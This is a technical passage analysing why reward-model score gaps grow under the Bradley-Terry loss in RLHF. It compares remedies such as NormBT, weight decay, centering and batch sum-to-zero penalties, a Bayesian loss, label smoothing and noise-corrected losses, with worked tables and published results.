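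Both theorems assume that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that with one example per step, Adam can converge to gradient descent's maximum-margin direction on some datasets, so the direction depends on how the data is batched. Small batches probably also weaken the acceleration. If a few pairs in a near-separable dataset stay misranked, each batch that contains one produces a large gradient. That gradient stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients for many steps and makes those steps smaller. The gaps should therefore grow fastest in reward models trained on the cleanest labels.

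### Why some gaps grow faster than others

In a network, the gradient for one pair has a second factor besides the push:

gradient = −σ(−Δ) · ∇(score of preferred − score of rejected)

The first factor is the prediction error. The second measures how strongly the gap responds to a change in the weights. *When Distance Distracts* links this second factor to the representation distance, ‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the hidden states from which the score head computes the two scores. The link is exact for the score head, because a linear score changes with its weights at a rate equal to the hidden state. For the rest of the network, the paper derives only an upper bound, which assumes that responses with similar hidden states also react similarly to changes in the weights. The measurements support the approximation fairly well. Across pairs, the correlation between the distance and the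 full second factor was 0.93 in a model based on gemma-2b-it. In one based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

This makes inflation uneven. In the linear model, a pair's gap grows at a rate proportional to the square of its distance. Take two pairs that share no features, one with distance 1 and the other with distance 3, and train both at the same learning rate:

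| Steps t | Gap at distance 1 | Gap at distance 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.07 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 1.3 |

A time of 0.1 means one step with a tenth of the learning rate. The labels don't justify the difference, since each pair has one judgement in favour of one response. The ratio between the gaps is largest early in training and shrinks as the difference between them approaches a constant ln 9, or about 2.2. Reward models usually train briefly, so training may well stop while the imbalance is still large.

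Distance also varies systematically with the kind of pair. The network represents a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request very differently, but it represents a correct program and a copy with one wrong variable almost identically. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, *When Distance Distracts* finds the smallest distances and the weakest gradients in the reasoning category. It also finds that the gradient still rises with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Because real pairs share features, this imbalance affects other pairs too. Features that separate distant pairs, such as tone or format, gain weight quickly and can outweigh a small but decisive error in a new pair, changing which response ranks higher.

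Representation distances change during training. A gap equals the length of the score head's weight vector, times the representation distance, times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the difference in hidden states. It can therefore widen even if the score head doesn't change, and Hong and colleagues, covered in the next section, find that the growth occurs in the hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* reports that the mean distance changes substantially over training on both its datasets and under every loss it compares, while distances still vary widely between pairs.

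The paper's remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖

where μ is a running mean of the distance that takes 10% of its value from the current batch at each step. The gradient computation treats this weight as a constant. A pair at the average distance has a weight of about 1, closer pairs count for more and distant pairs for less. The running mean turns out to be essential. When the researchers weighted by 1/‖h_w − h_l‖ alone, average accuracy on RewardBench dropped to 67.78%, below the plain loss. A likely reason is that any drift in the distances then rescales all the weights together, which amounts to an unplanned change in the learning rate.

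With the running mean, NormBT beat the plain loss in all four settings. Each used 80,000 training pairs, and the figures are percentages of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly:

| Base model | Training data | Average, plain → NormBT | Reasoning, plain → NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 72.25 → 73.57 | 75.41 → 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 75.24 → 76.96 | 71.70 → 76.93 |
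| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 78.63 → 80.12 | 77.46 → 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 80.31 → 81.48 | 67.05 → 74.60 |

The researchers tuned the learning rate of the plain loss with a grid search, so the comparison looks fair. They trained each method with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs and found an average gain of 1.46 ± 0.61 points. Reasoning gained 5.16 ± 2.13 points, which accounts for 1.29 of the 1.46, and the other three categories hardly changed. The theory predicts this pattern. Normalizing the hidden states before the score head left the average at 72.25, which also fits the theory. Normalization puts all hidden states on a common scale but leaves some pairs much closer together than others.

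These results concern ranking. NormBT shouldn't stop the scores from inflating, because its weights are always positive and every gap still grows on separable data. It also only partly evens out the growth. In the linear model, it makes a gap's growth rate proportional to the distance instead of its square, so the growth rates of the two pairs in the earlier example start at a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Adam would cancel a factor common to all pairs, but not the greater influence of distant pairs within a batch, so I expect the bias to persist with Adam too.

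### One epoch, the learning rate and the size of the dataset

The usual protection against growing reward gaps is to stop training early. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes training reward models for a single epoch as standard practice to avoid overfitting.

In the first epoch, each pair is new to the model, so its label is as informative as a held-out label. If a share p of annotators would prefer the first response, the average push on the gap Δ is p − σ(Δ), which is negative once the gap exceeds the log odds of preference. Labels from annotators who disagree therefore help reduce overconfident gaps. In the second epoch the same labels repeat, and on a pair with one judgement the push can only widen the gap. The first epoch's protection depends on noise in the labels. If a stronger reward model supplies them and always prefers the response it scores higher,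 p is 0 or 1 and the gaps can grow from the first step.

Stopping very early makes the size of each arm's score depend on how often annotators compared it, as Zhu and colleagues show for a bandit. After one gradient step from equal scores, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, multiplied by the learning rate. In their three-armed example, arm 1 has about 460 more wins than losses, while arm 3 has just one more if it wins its only comparison. Arm 1 therefore ranks first, whereas full maximum likelihood would put arm 3 infinitely far ahead. But an excellent response with few comparisons would also rank below a mediocre one with many.

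The evidence that further epochs damage accuracy is mixed. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs at three learning rates. They picked the best model for each of eighteen combinations of base model and training data, and eight of those models had trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well in reinforcement learning had also trained for more than one epoch. This second result is weaker evidence because they reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, which can hide a later decline. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, trained reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. A separate analysis in the paper continued to five epochs and found no significant drop in accuracy.

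Scores can keep growing while accuracy holds steady, so steady accuracy doesn't show that extra epochs are safe for the scale. Zhu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which penalizes overconfident mistakes and so favours a roughly calibrated scale. Selecting by accuracy doesn't favour calibration in this way, so developers using different rules on the same run could end up with quite different scales.

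How the learning rate affects the score scale depends on the length of the run. While the gaps are small, they are proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so doubling either one doubles the gaps. Late in a long run of gradient descent on separable data, doubling either one adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the smallest gaps. Soudry and colleagues derive this late-run result for datasets in which the closest pairs span all the others. With Adam, the proportional phase lasts much longer. A weight can normally move no further than about the learning rate times the number of steps, and that product varies sixtyfold across the grid that Malik and colleagues used, which runs from one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000001 to three epochs at 0.00002. Models from opposite corners of the grid could have similar accuracy and very different score scales.

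More data can move the scale in either direction. In one-epoch training, a larger dataset means more steps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 600 comparisons per update and a constant learning rate, so the smallest run made one update and the largest made 500. In the main experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied noiseless labels, so the labels did not limit the growth in reward gaps. The scale does not affect their best-of-n results, which depend only on the ranking. However, if policies were trained against these models with a fixed β, changing the amount of data would probably also change the optimization pressure.

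When labels are noisy, a larger dataset is harder to separate and, at least for linear scores, inflates the fitted weights less. One epoch on a large, noisy dataset should therefore raise the score gaps towards the log odds and keep them there, while repeated passes over a small or very clean dataset should push the gaps past the log odds.

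## Penalties on scores, weights and hidden states

On separable data, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow. Adding a penalty that rises faster than the loss falls gives the total loss a minimum, so the scale no longer depends on when training stops. This only works if the penalty acts on the gaps, but several common penalties act mainly on the scores' shared offset.

### How a penalty makes the gap finite

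Take a single pair and add a squared penalty on its gap, with a strength λ > 0:

loss = log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (λ/2)Δ²

The first term pushes the gap wider with strength σ(−Δ), and the second pushes back with strength λΔ. The gap settles where they balance:

σ(−Δ) = λΔ

In the condition 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ, the left side falls towards zero as Δ grows and the right side rises from zero, so there is exactly one solution. If only a share p of annotators prefer the first response, the condition becomes p − σ(Δ) = λΔ.

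| λ | Gap if all agree | Gap at 99% agreement | Gap at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 4.60 | 2.20 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 4.24 | 2.17 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.59 | 1.24 |

The penalty shrinks correct gaps as well as infinite ones. At λ = 0.01, it shrinks the gap only slightly for a pair with 90% agreement, but it nearly erases the difference between 99% agreement and unanimity. In return, the scale becomes insensitive to the exact value of λ, since dividing λ by ten adds only about two units to the largest gap.

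A penalty this mild does not calibrate an overfitted model. The earlier model, which ranks 99.3% of its training pairs correctly but only 75% of new pairs, needs a λ of about 0.22 to reach the calibrated gap of 1.10. Developers can find such a value by minimizing the loss on held-out pairs, but not by measuring accuracy alone.

A penalty also has little effect if training stops before the gap gets near its limit. In the single-pair example of the previous section, plain gradient descent needs about 30 steps to reach a gap of 3.4 and about 190 to reach 5.2. Adam needs fewer steps, but it cannot keep increasing the gap beyond the limit, because the gradient changes sign there.

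### Weight decay and priors on scores

Weight decay penalizes the weights instead of the scores, usually by adding (κ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. For a linear score and a single pair with feature difference d, the shortest weight vector that produces a gap Δ has squared length Δ²/‖d‖². Weight decay is then equivalent to a gap penalty with λ = κ/‖d‖², which is weaker for pairs whose features are farther apart. With κ = 0.01, the gap settles at 3.4 when ‖d‖ = 1 and at 5.2 when ‖d‖ = 3. Weight decay therefore bounds the scale but preserves most of the imbalance between near and distant pairs.

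In Bayesian terms, a squared penalty on the weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a belief before seeing the data that large weights are unlikely. A squared penalty on the scores corresponds to the same kind of prior on the scores. The prior on weights implies that responses with similar features have similar scores, which is reasonable for two phrasings of the same answer but wrong for a program and a copy of it with one faulty variable.

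Weight decay and gap penalties also differ in their effect on rare features. Suppose the earlier phrase, which appears in three pairs out of a million and always in the preferred response, is all that separates those pairs. If training minimizes the average loss plus weight decay with κ = 0.01, the three pairs contribute so little to the average that the phrase's weight settles near 0.00015, and the phrase has almost no influence. A gap penalty with λ = 0.01 affects the phrase's weight only through those three pairs, so it leaves their gaps at 3.4. Three unanimous judgements are some evidence, and the sensible gap is probably between these two values.

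A true prior is also applied only once per pair, however many people judge it. If nine out of ten annotators prefer response A, a Gaussian prior on the gap with λ = 0.01 gives an estimated gap of 2.17. Adding the same penalty to each of the ten training rows gives 2.00, and collecting more votes in the same proportion would not change that estimate.

A prior centred on zero is an odd choice for a pretrained language model. *Would I Lie To You?*, a 2024 paper on adding reward heads to language models, warns that it can contribute to a model forgetting what it learned before fine-tuning. Centring the prior on the pretrained weights avoids this and still limits how far training can push the scores.

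Weight decay is usually too weak to help or hurt. AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, multiplies each weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient at every step. In one of the training runs described below, the learning rates across all steps add up to about 0.0006, so even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only about 0.006%.

### Fixing the offset or bounding the scale

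Researchers use the word "centering" for two penalties with quite different effects. One squares the sum of the two scores in a pair, (r_w + r_l)², where r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l that of the rejected one. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues used it in 2023 in work on ensembles of reward models, and the TRL training library offers it as an option. If the scores are +c and −c, their sum is zero and so is the penalty, however large c becomes. The other penalty squares each score separately, and the identity

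r_w² + r_l² = ½(r_w + r_l)² + ½Δ²

shows that it contains the first penalty plus a penalty on the gap. With a coefficient λ, its effect on a single pair's gap is exactly that of (λ/2)Δ².

| Penalty | Value for scores +c and −c | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| (r_w + r_l)² | 0 | each pair's offset |
| square of the batch's mean score | 0 | the average offset |
| r_w² + r_l² | 2c² | each pair's offset and its gap |
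| Δ² | 4c² | the gap |

The squared-sum penalty can limit the scale indirectly when responses appear in more than one pair. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. The penalty is zero only if B's score is the negative of both A's and C's, which would make A and C equal. The total loss is lowest when A and C are equally far above and below B, and with a coefficient of 0.01 those gaps are about 2.8. But in most preference data each response appears once, so a flexible network can centre every pair on zero while the gaps keep growing. Centring every pair also has the drawback of giving two excellent answers to one prompt the same average score as two terrible answers to another.

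There is little evidence that the squared-sum penalty improves accuracy. *BaseReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for images and text, tests coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the penalty out of its standard recipe.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, tested the version that does bound the scale. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues for it, but their formula and pseudocode square each score separately. Their training pairs come from mathematical web pages, with the true continuation of a passage labelled as preferred and continuations of other passages in the batch labelled as rejected. These labels are noisy, but they always favour the true continuation, so none of them directly pushes the score gap to narrow. On validation data, the gap grew and then levelled off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens both with and without the penalty,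 but at a much smaller value with the penalty. Fan and colleagues report a penalized gap of around 4, while the single-pair formula gives 3.4 for the coefficient of 0.01 used in their main runs. They find it somewhat reassuring that a strong public reward model produced a similar gap on their data, but that model's scale is also arbitrary.

The penalty had a mixed effect on accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the penalized model's best average score was 7.7 points above its untrained starting point, compared with 6.4 without the penalty. But the unpenalized model reached slightly higher peaks on mathematics, safety and the remaining tasks, presumably at different moments in training. The difference was larger for best-of-n selection on grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose with n and levelled off when the penalty was used, but without it, accuracy peaked at a small n and eventually fell below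 that of picking an answer at random.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents extreme scores that best-of-n would select. This can be right only if the penalty changed the ranking, since uniform growth in scores cannot affect which response comes first. A squared penalty is greatest for the largest scores, so it could plausibly shrink a few spurious outliers more than the rest. The comparison covers one base model and apparently one random seed, so it is a reason to try the penalty but not a reliable measure of its benefit.

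### Where the growth happens in the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced the growth of the gaps to the hidden states. A score is the product of the length of the score head's weight vector W, the length of the hidden state h, and the cosine of the angle between them. A gap is the same product with h replaced by the difference between the two responses' hidden states. They trained models with one to three billion parameters from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, using four random seeds each. The norm of W started near 1 and ended between about 0.98 and 1.005, but the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training. These distances also became more spread out, with a long tail of very distant pairs.

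Hong and colleagues attribute the head's stability to its gradient, σ(−Δ) · (h_w − h_l), which stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training and σ(−Δ) is small later. The low learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Their three-billion-parameter models trained for 400 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.000003. If the optimizer was Adam, each weight could move by roughly 0.0006, and the whole head by about 0.03. The rest of the network has billions of weights, whose tiny changes add up. A longer run or a higher learning rate could well make the head grow too.

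They also argue that the spread of the hidden-state norms, ‖h‖, is a main cause of overoptimization. By overoptimization they mean that a reward model improves on familiar data while it stalls or gets worse elsewhere, not that a policy exploits the reward model. Their own plots make the norms an unlikely direct cause of large score gaps. The plotted norms all lie between about 90.75 and 92.75 in the larger Llama model, and between about 174 and 186 in the larger Qwen model. If the angle between the hidden state and the weight vector is fixed, a 2% or 7% difference in the norm changes a score by the same percentage. Most of the growth in the gaps must come from hidden states pointing in increasingly different directions.

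### The batch sum-to-zero penalty

To restrain the scores, Hong and colleagues add a penalty they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, or BSR. Let m be the average of all the scores in a batch, preferred and rejected together. The loss becomes

Bradley-Terry loss + λm²

They compare it with the plain loss and three alternatives:

- *Normalized*: −log σ(Δ / √(r_w² + r_l²)). Multiplying both scores by the same number changes nothing, so the loss gives no reason to inflate them. But the fraction can't exceed √2, so the predicted preference never gets above 80%.
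- *Hinge*: max(0, m₀ − Δ), which stops pushing once the gap reaches a fixed bound m₀.
- *Margin-boosting*: the plain loss plus −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), which pushes every preferred score above zero and every rejected score below it. They included it expecting it to do worse.

All the models trained on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the labels and served as the gold standard. The four tests used new responses to the training prompts from the same 17 models, new prompts with the same models, the training prompts with four new models, and new prompts with the new models. The first test measures accuracy. The others use Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. These are averages over the four base models:

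| Loss | Familiar prompts and models | New prompts | New models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.838 | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| Hinge | 0.836 | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| Normalized | 0.810 | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Margin-boosting | 0.829 | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.539 |

BSR does best, but only slightly. Its gain of 0.015 in the last column means it ranks about three-quarters of a percentage point more pairs correctly. The gain ranges from almost nothing for the smaller Qwen model to 0.024 for the larger one. The hinge loss limits the gaps directly but did no better than the plain loss, which counts against the theory that large gaps cause poor generalization, though the limit may rarely have mattered if m₀ was high. The failure of margin-boosting fits the theory, but that loss also requires the worse of two good answers to score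 below zero, which could be harmful by itself.

### What the batch penalty actually penalizes

Differentiating the penalty shows that it doesn't restrain the gaps. If a batch contains B pairs, m is the sum of 2B scores divided by 2B, and the derivative of m² with respect to any one score is

2m · 1/(2B) = m/B

The penalty m², the square of the batch's mean score, pushes every score in the batch equally, so the preferred and rejected scores move together and the gap between them doesn't change. In their May 2025 preprint, Hong and colleagues give a different gradient, in which the individual score r replaces the batch mean m, and use it to argue that the penalty holds back outliers in both directions. That gradient belongs to another penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which, unlike m², bounds the scale. For a batch with scores of +100 and −100, m² is zero, while the mean of the squares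 is 10,000. The abstract of their ICML version still describes a penalty that centres each batch's reward sum on zero, as m² does.

A penalty on the batch mean score m doesn't bound the margin within a pair, because m depends only on each pair's sum. A pair scored +c and −c contributes nothing to m, however large c is. Random variation between batches makes m differ from zero even when the overall average is zero, so the penalty slightly discourages spread in the scores, but only through the pair sums.

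The rewards logged during policy training also look like a shift in the offset. The policy's average reward ranged from roughly 1 to 3 under the plain three-billion-parameter reward model and from roughly −0.75 to 1 under the BSR model. Rewards were about two units lower under the BSR model, but the width of the range was nearly the same.

BSR may improve the ranking by making the scores less sensitive to the part of the hidden state that all responses share. Write h = h̄ + δ, where h̄ is the average hidden state. The average score is then W · h̄, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores because it cancels within each pair. Suppose responses in an unfamiliar style have a shared part that is 7% larger. With an average score of 2, their scores rise by 0.14 even though the responses are no better, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. BSR drives W · h̄ towards zero and removes this error.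 This explanation fits the pattern of the gains, which are tiny on familiar data and larger on new prompts and new models, but nobody has tested it. Penalizing the mean of the squared scores instead, at the same λ, would show whether bounding the scale adds anything.

### Harder comparisons and shorter answers

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison on RM-Bench with eight-billion-parameter reward models. RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones.

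| Model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hard accuracy rises by 7.9 points, easy accuracy falls by 6.5, and overall accuracy doesn't change. The model seems to rely less on style, which helps when the worse response has the better style and hurts when the better response does. Hong and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators found hard accuracy to be the best predictor of how well a trained policy performs, and easy accuracy to have almost no predictive value. This suggests that the gain in hard accuracy is worth the loss in easy accuracy.

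The plain model here is Skywork's public checkpoint, which another team trained on the same preference data, so its training may differ in more than the missing penalty. This is less of a concern for hard accuracy, because the run with the weakest penalty nearly matches the checkpoint, and the gains grow steadily with λ from there. It is more of a concern for the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions they use. The effective rank of Skywork's model rose from 23.3 on its training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the BSR model's stayed at about 33.5. Hong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of overfitting, but other differences between the two training runs could also produce it.

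They then trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled response with the average of the others for the same prompt. In the controlled experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy for five epochs against each three-billion-parameter reward model, with β = 0.05. ArmoRM again provided the gold reward, which stalled in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with BSR. The policy's KL divergence also grew more smoothly with BSR.

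The change in offset can't explain this directly, because RLOO with two responses per prompt, as in these runs, uses only the difference between their scores, so any common offset cancels. The BSR model must have differed in its ranking or in the relative sizes of its score gaps. The most likely reason is that it ranks unfamiliar responses better, since a policy produces more of these as it trains.

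The eight-billion-parameter reward models gave a less clear result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for its liking for long answers:

| Policy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Trained with Skywork's reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is relative. The absolute difference is 0.61 points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is less than the expected sampling error. The fall in length is far too large to be chance, and it agrees with the RM-Bench result, because a reward model that gives less weight to elaborate style trains a policy to write less. The two reward models also differed in scale, with logged rewards from about −11 to −5 for Skywork's model and from about −1 to 1 for BSR, so the same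 β may have constrained the BSR run much more tightly.

### Keeping hidden states useful for text

In 2024, Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed regularizing the hidden states themselves. Their reward model, GRM, keeps the language model's ability to predict text and trains on a text-generation loss together with the preference loss. Both losses use the same hidden states, so training cannot freely reshape them to fit the preference labels.

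Adding a text-generation loss doesn't give the preference loss a finite optimum. The added loss doesn't depend on the score head, so on separable data scaling up the head's weights still lowers the total loss. Regularizing the hidden states could still limit inflation in a short run, because Hong and colleagues found that the hidden states had grown while the head had hardly changed. Like NormBT, the method is mainly meant to improve ranking on new data.

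*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) reports an average RM-Bench score of 68.2 for a released GRM model, compared with 70.2 for Skywork's plain Bradley-Terry model. The GRM model is better at code (57.8 vs. 53.2) but worse at chat (62.7 vs. 69.3). Different teams trained the two models with different recipes, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the regularization itself.

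### A Bayesian loss with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang designed their reward model to have a finite optimum. It reads N example preferences before it judges a new pair, so users can change its standards without retraining. For each response it outputs a utility u and a confidence. It gives each pair a Beta distribution, a bell- or slope-shaped curve over preference probabilities from 0 to 1, rather than a single probability. The distribution's mean is σ(u_w − u_l), the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and the confidences determine how narrow it is.

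The loss has two parts. One rewards the model for giving high probability to the recorded choice. The other is a KL divergence that measures how far the Beta distribution has moved from a uniform one, with a weight λ/N. (This KL term applies to the reward model's beliefs about a pair and has nothing to do with the penalty on the policy.) For a single pair, Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss has exactly one minimum, where the mean is

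(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

The corresponding gap in utility is ln(1 + N/λ). At λ = 1 and N = 1 the mean is 2/3, which is the Bayesian posterior mean after one observation with a uniform prior on the preference rate. In general, the loss gives one label the weight of N/λ observations.

| λ | Examples N | Best mean | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 98.8% | 4.39 |
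| 0.1 | 16 | 99.4% | 5.08 |

The explicit limit makes λ easier to interpret than the strength of a squared penalty. In effect, the model trains towards a probability below 100%, much as it would with soft labels. But with the preferred setting of λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, one label counts as 160 observations, and the limit is hardly tighter than that of a squared penalty with λ = 0.001.

The theorem guarantees that the best reward gap on a training pair is finite if the model can choose its outputs for that pair freely. Hong, Tang and Wang describe this as a guarantee against overoptimization, but it is narrower than that, because a model with finite gaps can still rank a new pair wrongly, and a policy can exploit a wrong ranking whatever the scale of the rewards.

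The experiments show that the KL term changes the model's behaviour. The researchers reversed a share of the example preferences and compared it with the share of the model's choices that then followed the reversed standard. With 32 examples, the two shares differed on average by 0.26 for an in-context model with the plain loss, 0.25 for the Bayesian model without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed KL weight and 0.10 with the weight λ/N. The researchers call this calibration, though not in the usual sense of the word. If 30% of the examples are reversed, the original preference is still the better guess for every new pair, yet a model that always chose it would count as badly calibrated here.

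The gains in accuracy are modest. The model's RM-Bench average rises from 60.5 with one example to 70.8 with 64, just above Skywork's 70.2 with no examples. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 solved 53.8% of MATH-500. The figure was 51.4% with Skywork's reward model, 50.4% with an exact check of the answers and 50.2% with λ = 0.5. The stronger regularization did worse than the plain loss. These runs used GRPO, which divides out the scale of the rewards within each group, and set β to zero, so they could not have shown a benefit from a bounded scale.

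For reinforcement learning, Hong, Tang and Wang multiply each response's utility by a positive confidence weight, a step they call heuristic. This step brings back the offset problem, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the loss unchanged but can change which product is larger. Suppose one response has utility 1 and weight 1, and another has utility 0.9 and weight 2. The second has the larger product, 1.8 against 1. Subtracting 2 from both utilities makes the first product larger, −1 against −2.2. A model that already bounds its gaps can therefore still need a penalty that fixes the offset. A penalty on (r_w + r_l)², applied to the utilities, would remove most of the freedom to shift them.

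## Label smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing limits the score gap by changing the labels rather than adding a penalty to the loss. The model trains as if the recorded winner had won with probability 1 − α, where α is a small number such as 0.1, so a finite score gap minimizes the loss even for an undisputed pair.

### A target below 100%

The smoothed loss on a pair is

loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ)

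Its slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − α), which is zero at

Δ = ln((1 − α) / α)

This gap is 2.20 for α = 0.1, 2.94 for α = 0.05 and 4.60 for α = 0.01. Training widens smaller gaps and narrows larger ones, because the gradient changes sign at this point. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no such turning point, because its upward push on the gap, σ(−Δ), is always positive.

Since −log σ(−Δ) equals −log σ(Δ) + Δ, the smoothed loss is the plain loss plus αΔ. Smoothing is therefore a linear penalty on the gap, and it reduces the push to widen the gap by the same α at every gap. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, smoothing slightly weakens the correction, whereas a squared penalty strengthens it by pulling the gap towards zero.

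The limit matters only if training gets near it. In the earlier single-pair example, plain gradient descent needs about 10 steps to reach a gap of 2.2 and about 100 to reach 4.6, so α = 0.01 would do little in a short run.

If a share p of annotators prefer the first response, smoothing changes the target probability from p to α + (1 − 2α)p. The best gaps are then:

| α | 75% agree | 90% agree | 99% agree | All agree |
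|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 2.20 |

The middle columns apply only when the training labels disagree, either on the same pair or on similar pairs. If each pair has one label and the network can fit each pair separately, the last column gives the target for every pair. With α = 0.1, the target reward gap is 2.20 whether the preferred response corrects a dangerous dose or only reads slightly better.

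The plain loss doesn't preserve the strength of preference in this situation either, because its reward gaps vary with representation distance. Unlike weight decay, smoothing removes that variation if training lasts long enough, because each pair's gap approaches the same limit.

### A regularizer or an error rate

Developers can treat α as a regularizer that limits confidence and tune it on held-out data. The model from earlier sections, which ranks 99.3% of its training pairs correctly but only 75% of new pairs, needs an α of about 0.25 to reach the calibrated gap of 1.10. With α = 0.1, its gaps would still be about 2.1. *RRPO* (2025) uses smoothing in this way to curb overconfidence in a reward model for emotional speech. Its formula spreads the smoothing weight over all classes, including the correct one, so with two classes a setting of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. That limits the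 gap to 2.94, whereas α = 0.1 limits it to 2.20.

Alternatively, α can stand for the share of labels that are wrong. Smoothing is then a poor correction if the training data already contain the errors. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A, but recording errors reverse one label in ten. A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers it again, to 1.13, just as a second round of recording errors would.

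When a network memorizes individual labels, disagreement among them no longer limits its confidence, but smoothing still does. Smoothing is therefore more useful for repeated passes over a small dataset than for one pass over a large, noisy one.

Published noise rates are not a reliable basis for choosing α. *ROPO* (2024) reports noise of 20–40% across several studies, but that figure includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for split labels on close pairs, and those splits alone produced the 21% of contradictory labels in the earlier simulation.

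### Correcting for wrong labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that does correct for random label errors. They assume that each label flips with a known probability ε, the same for every pair. Writing L(Δ) for the plain loss, their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(Δ) − ε · L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, it equals the plain loss on clean labels. They develop it mainly for direct preference optimization (DPO), but show that it applies to reward models too. Because L(−Δ) = L(Δ) + Δ, it simplifies to

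L(Δ) − Δ · ε / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing adds a multiple of the gap to the loss, and this correction subtracts one. With α and ε both at 0.1, the pushes on a recorded preference are:

| Gap Δ | Plain loss | Smoothed | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.100 | 0.125 |

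The corrected loss doesn't bound the reward gap. On a pair with a single label, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the gap never falls below 0.125, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm. In the single-pair example, the gap reaches about 127 after 1,000 steps, compared with 6.9 under the plain loss.

Opposing labels can limit the reward gap between A and B. If A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, the corrected loss fits a preference probability of (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, a recorded share of 82% gives 90%, which recovers the true gap of 2.20. But a recorded share of 90% gives 100%, which makes the gap infinite, while under the plain loss this happens only if A wins every recorded comparison.

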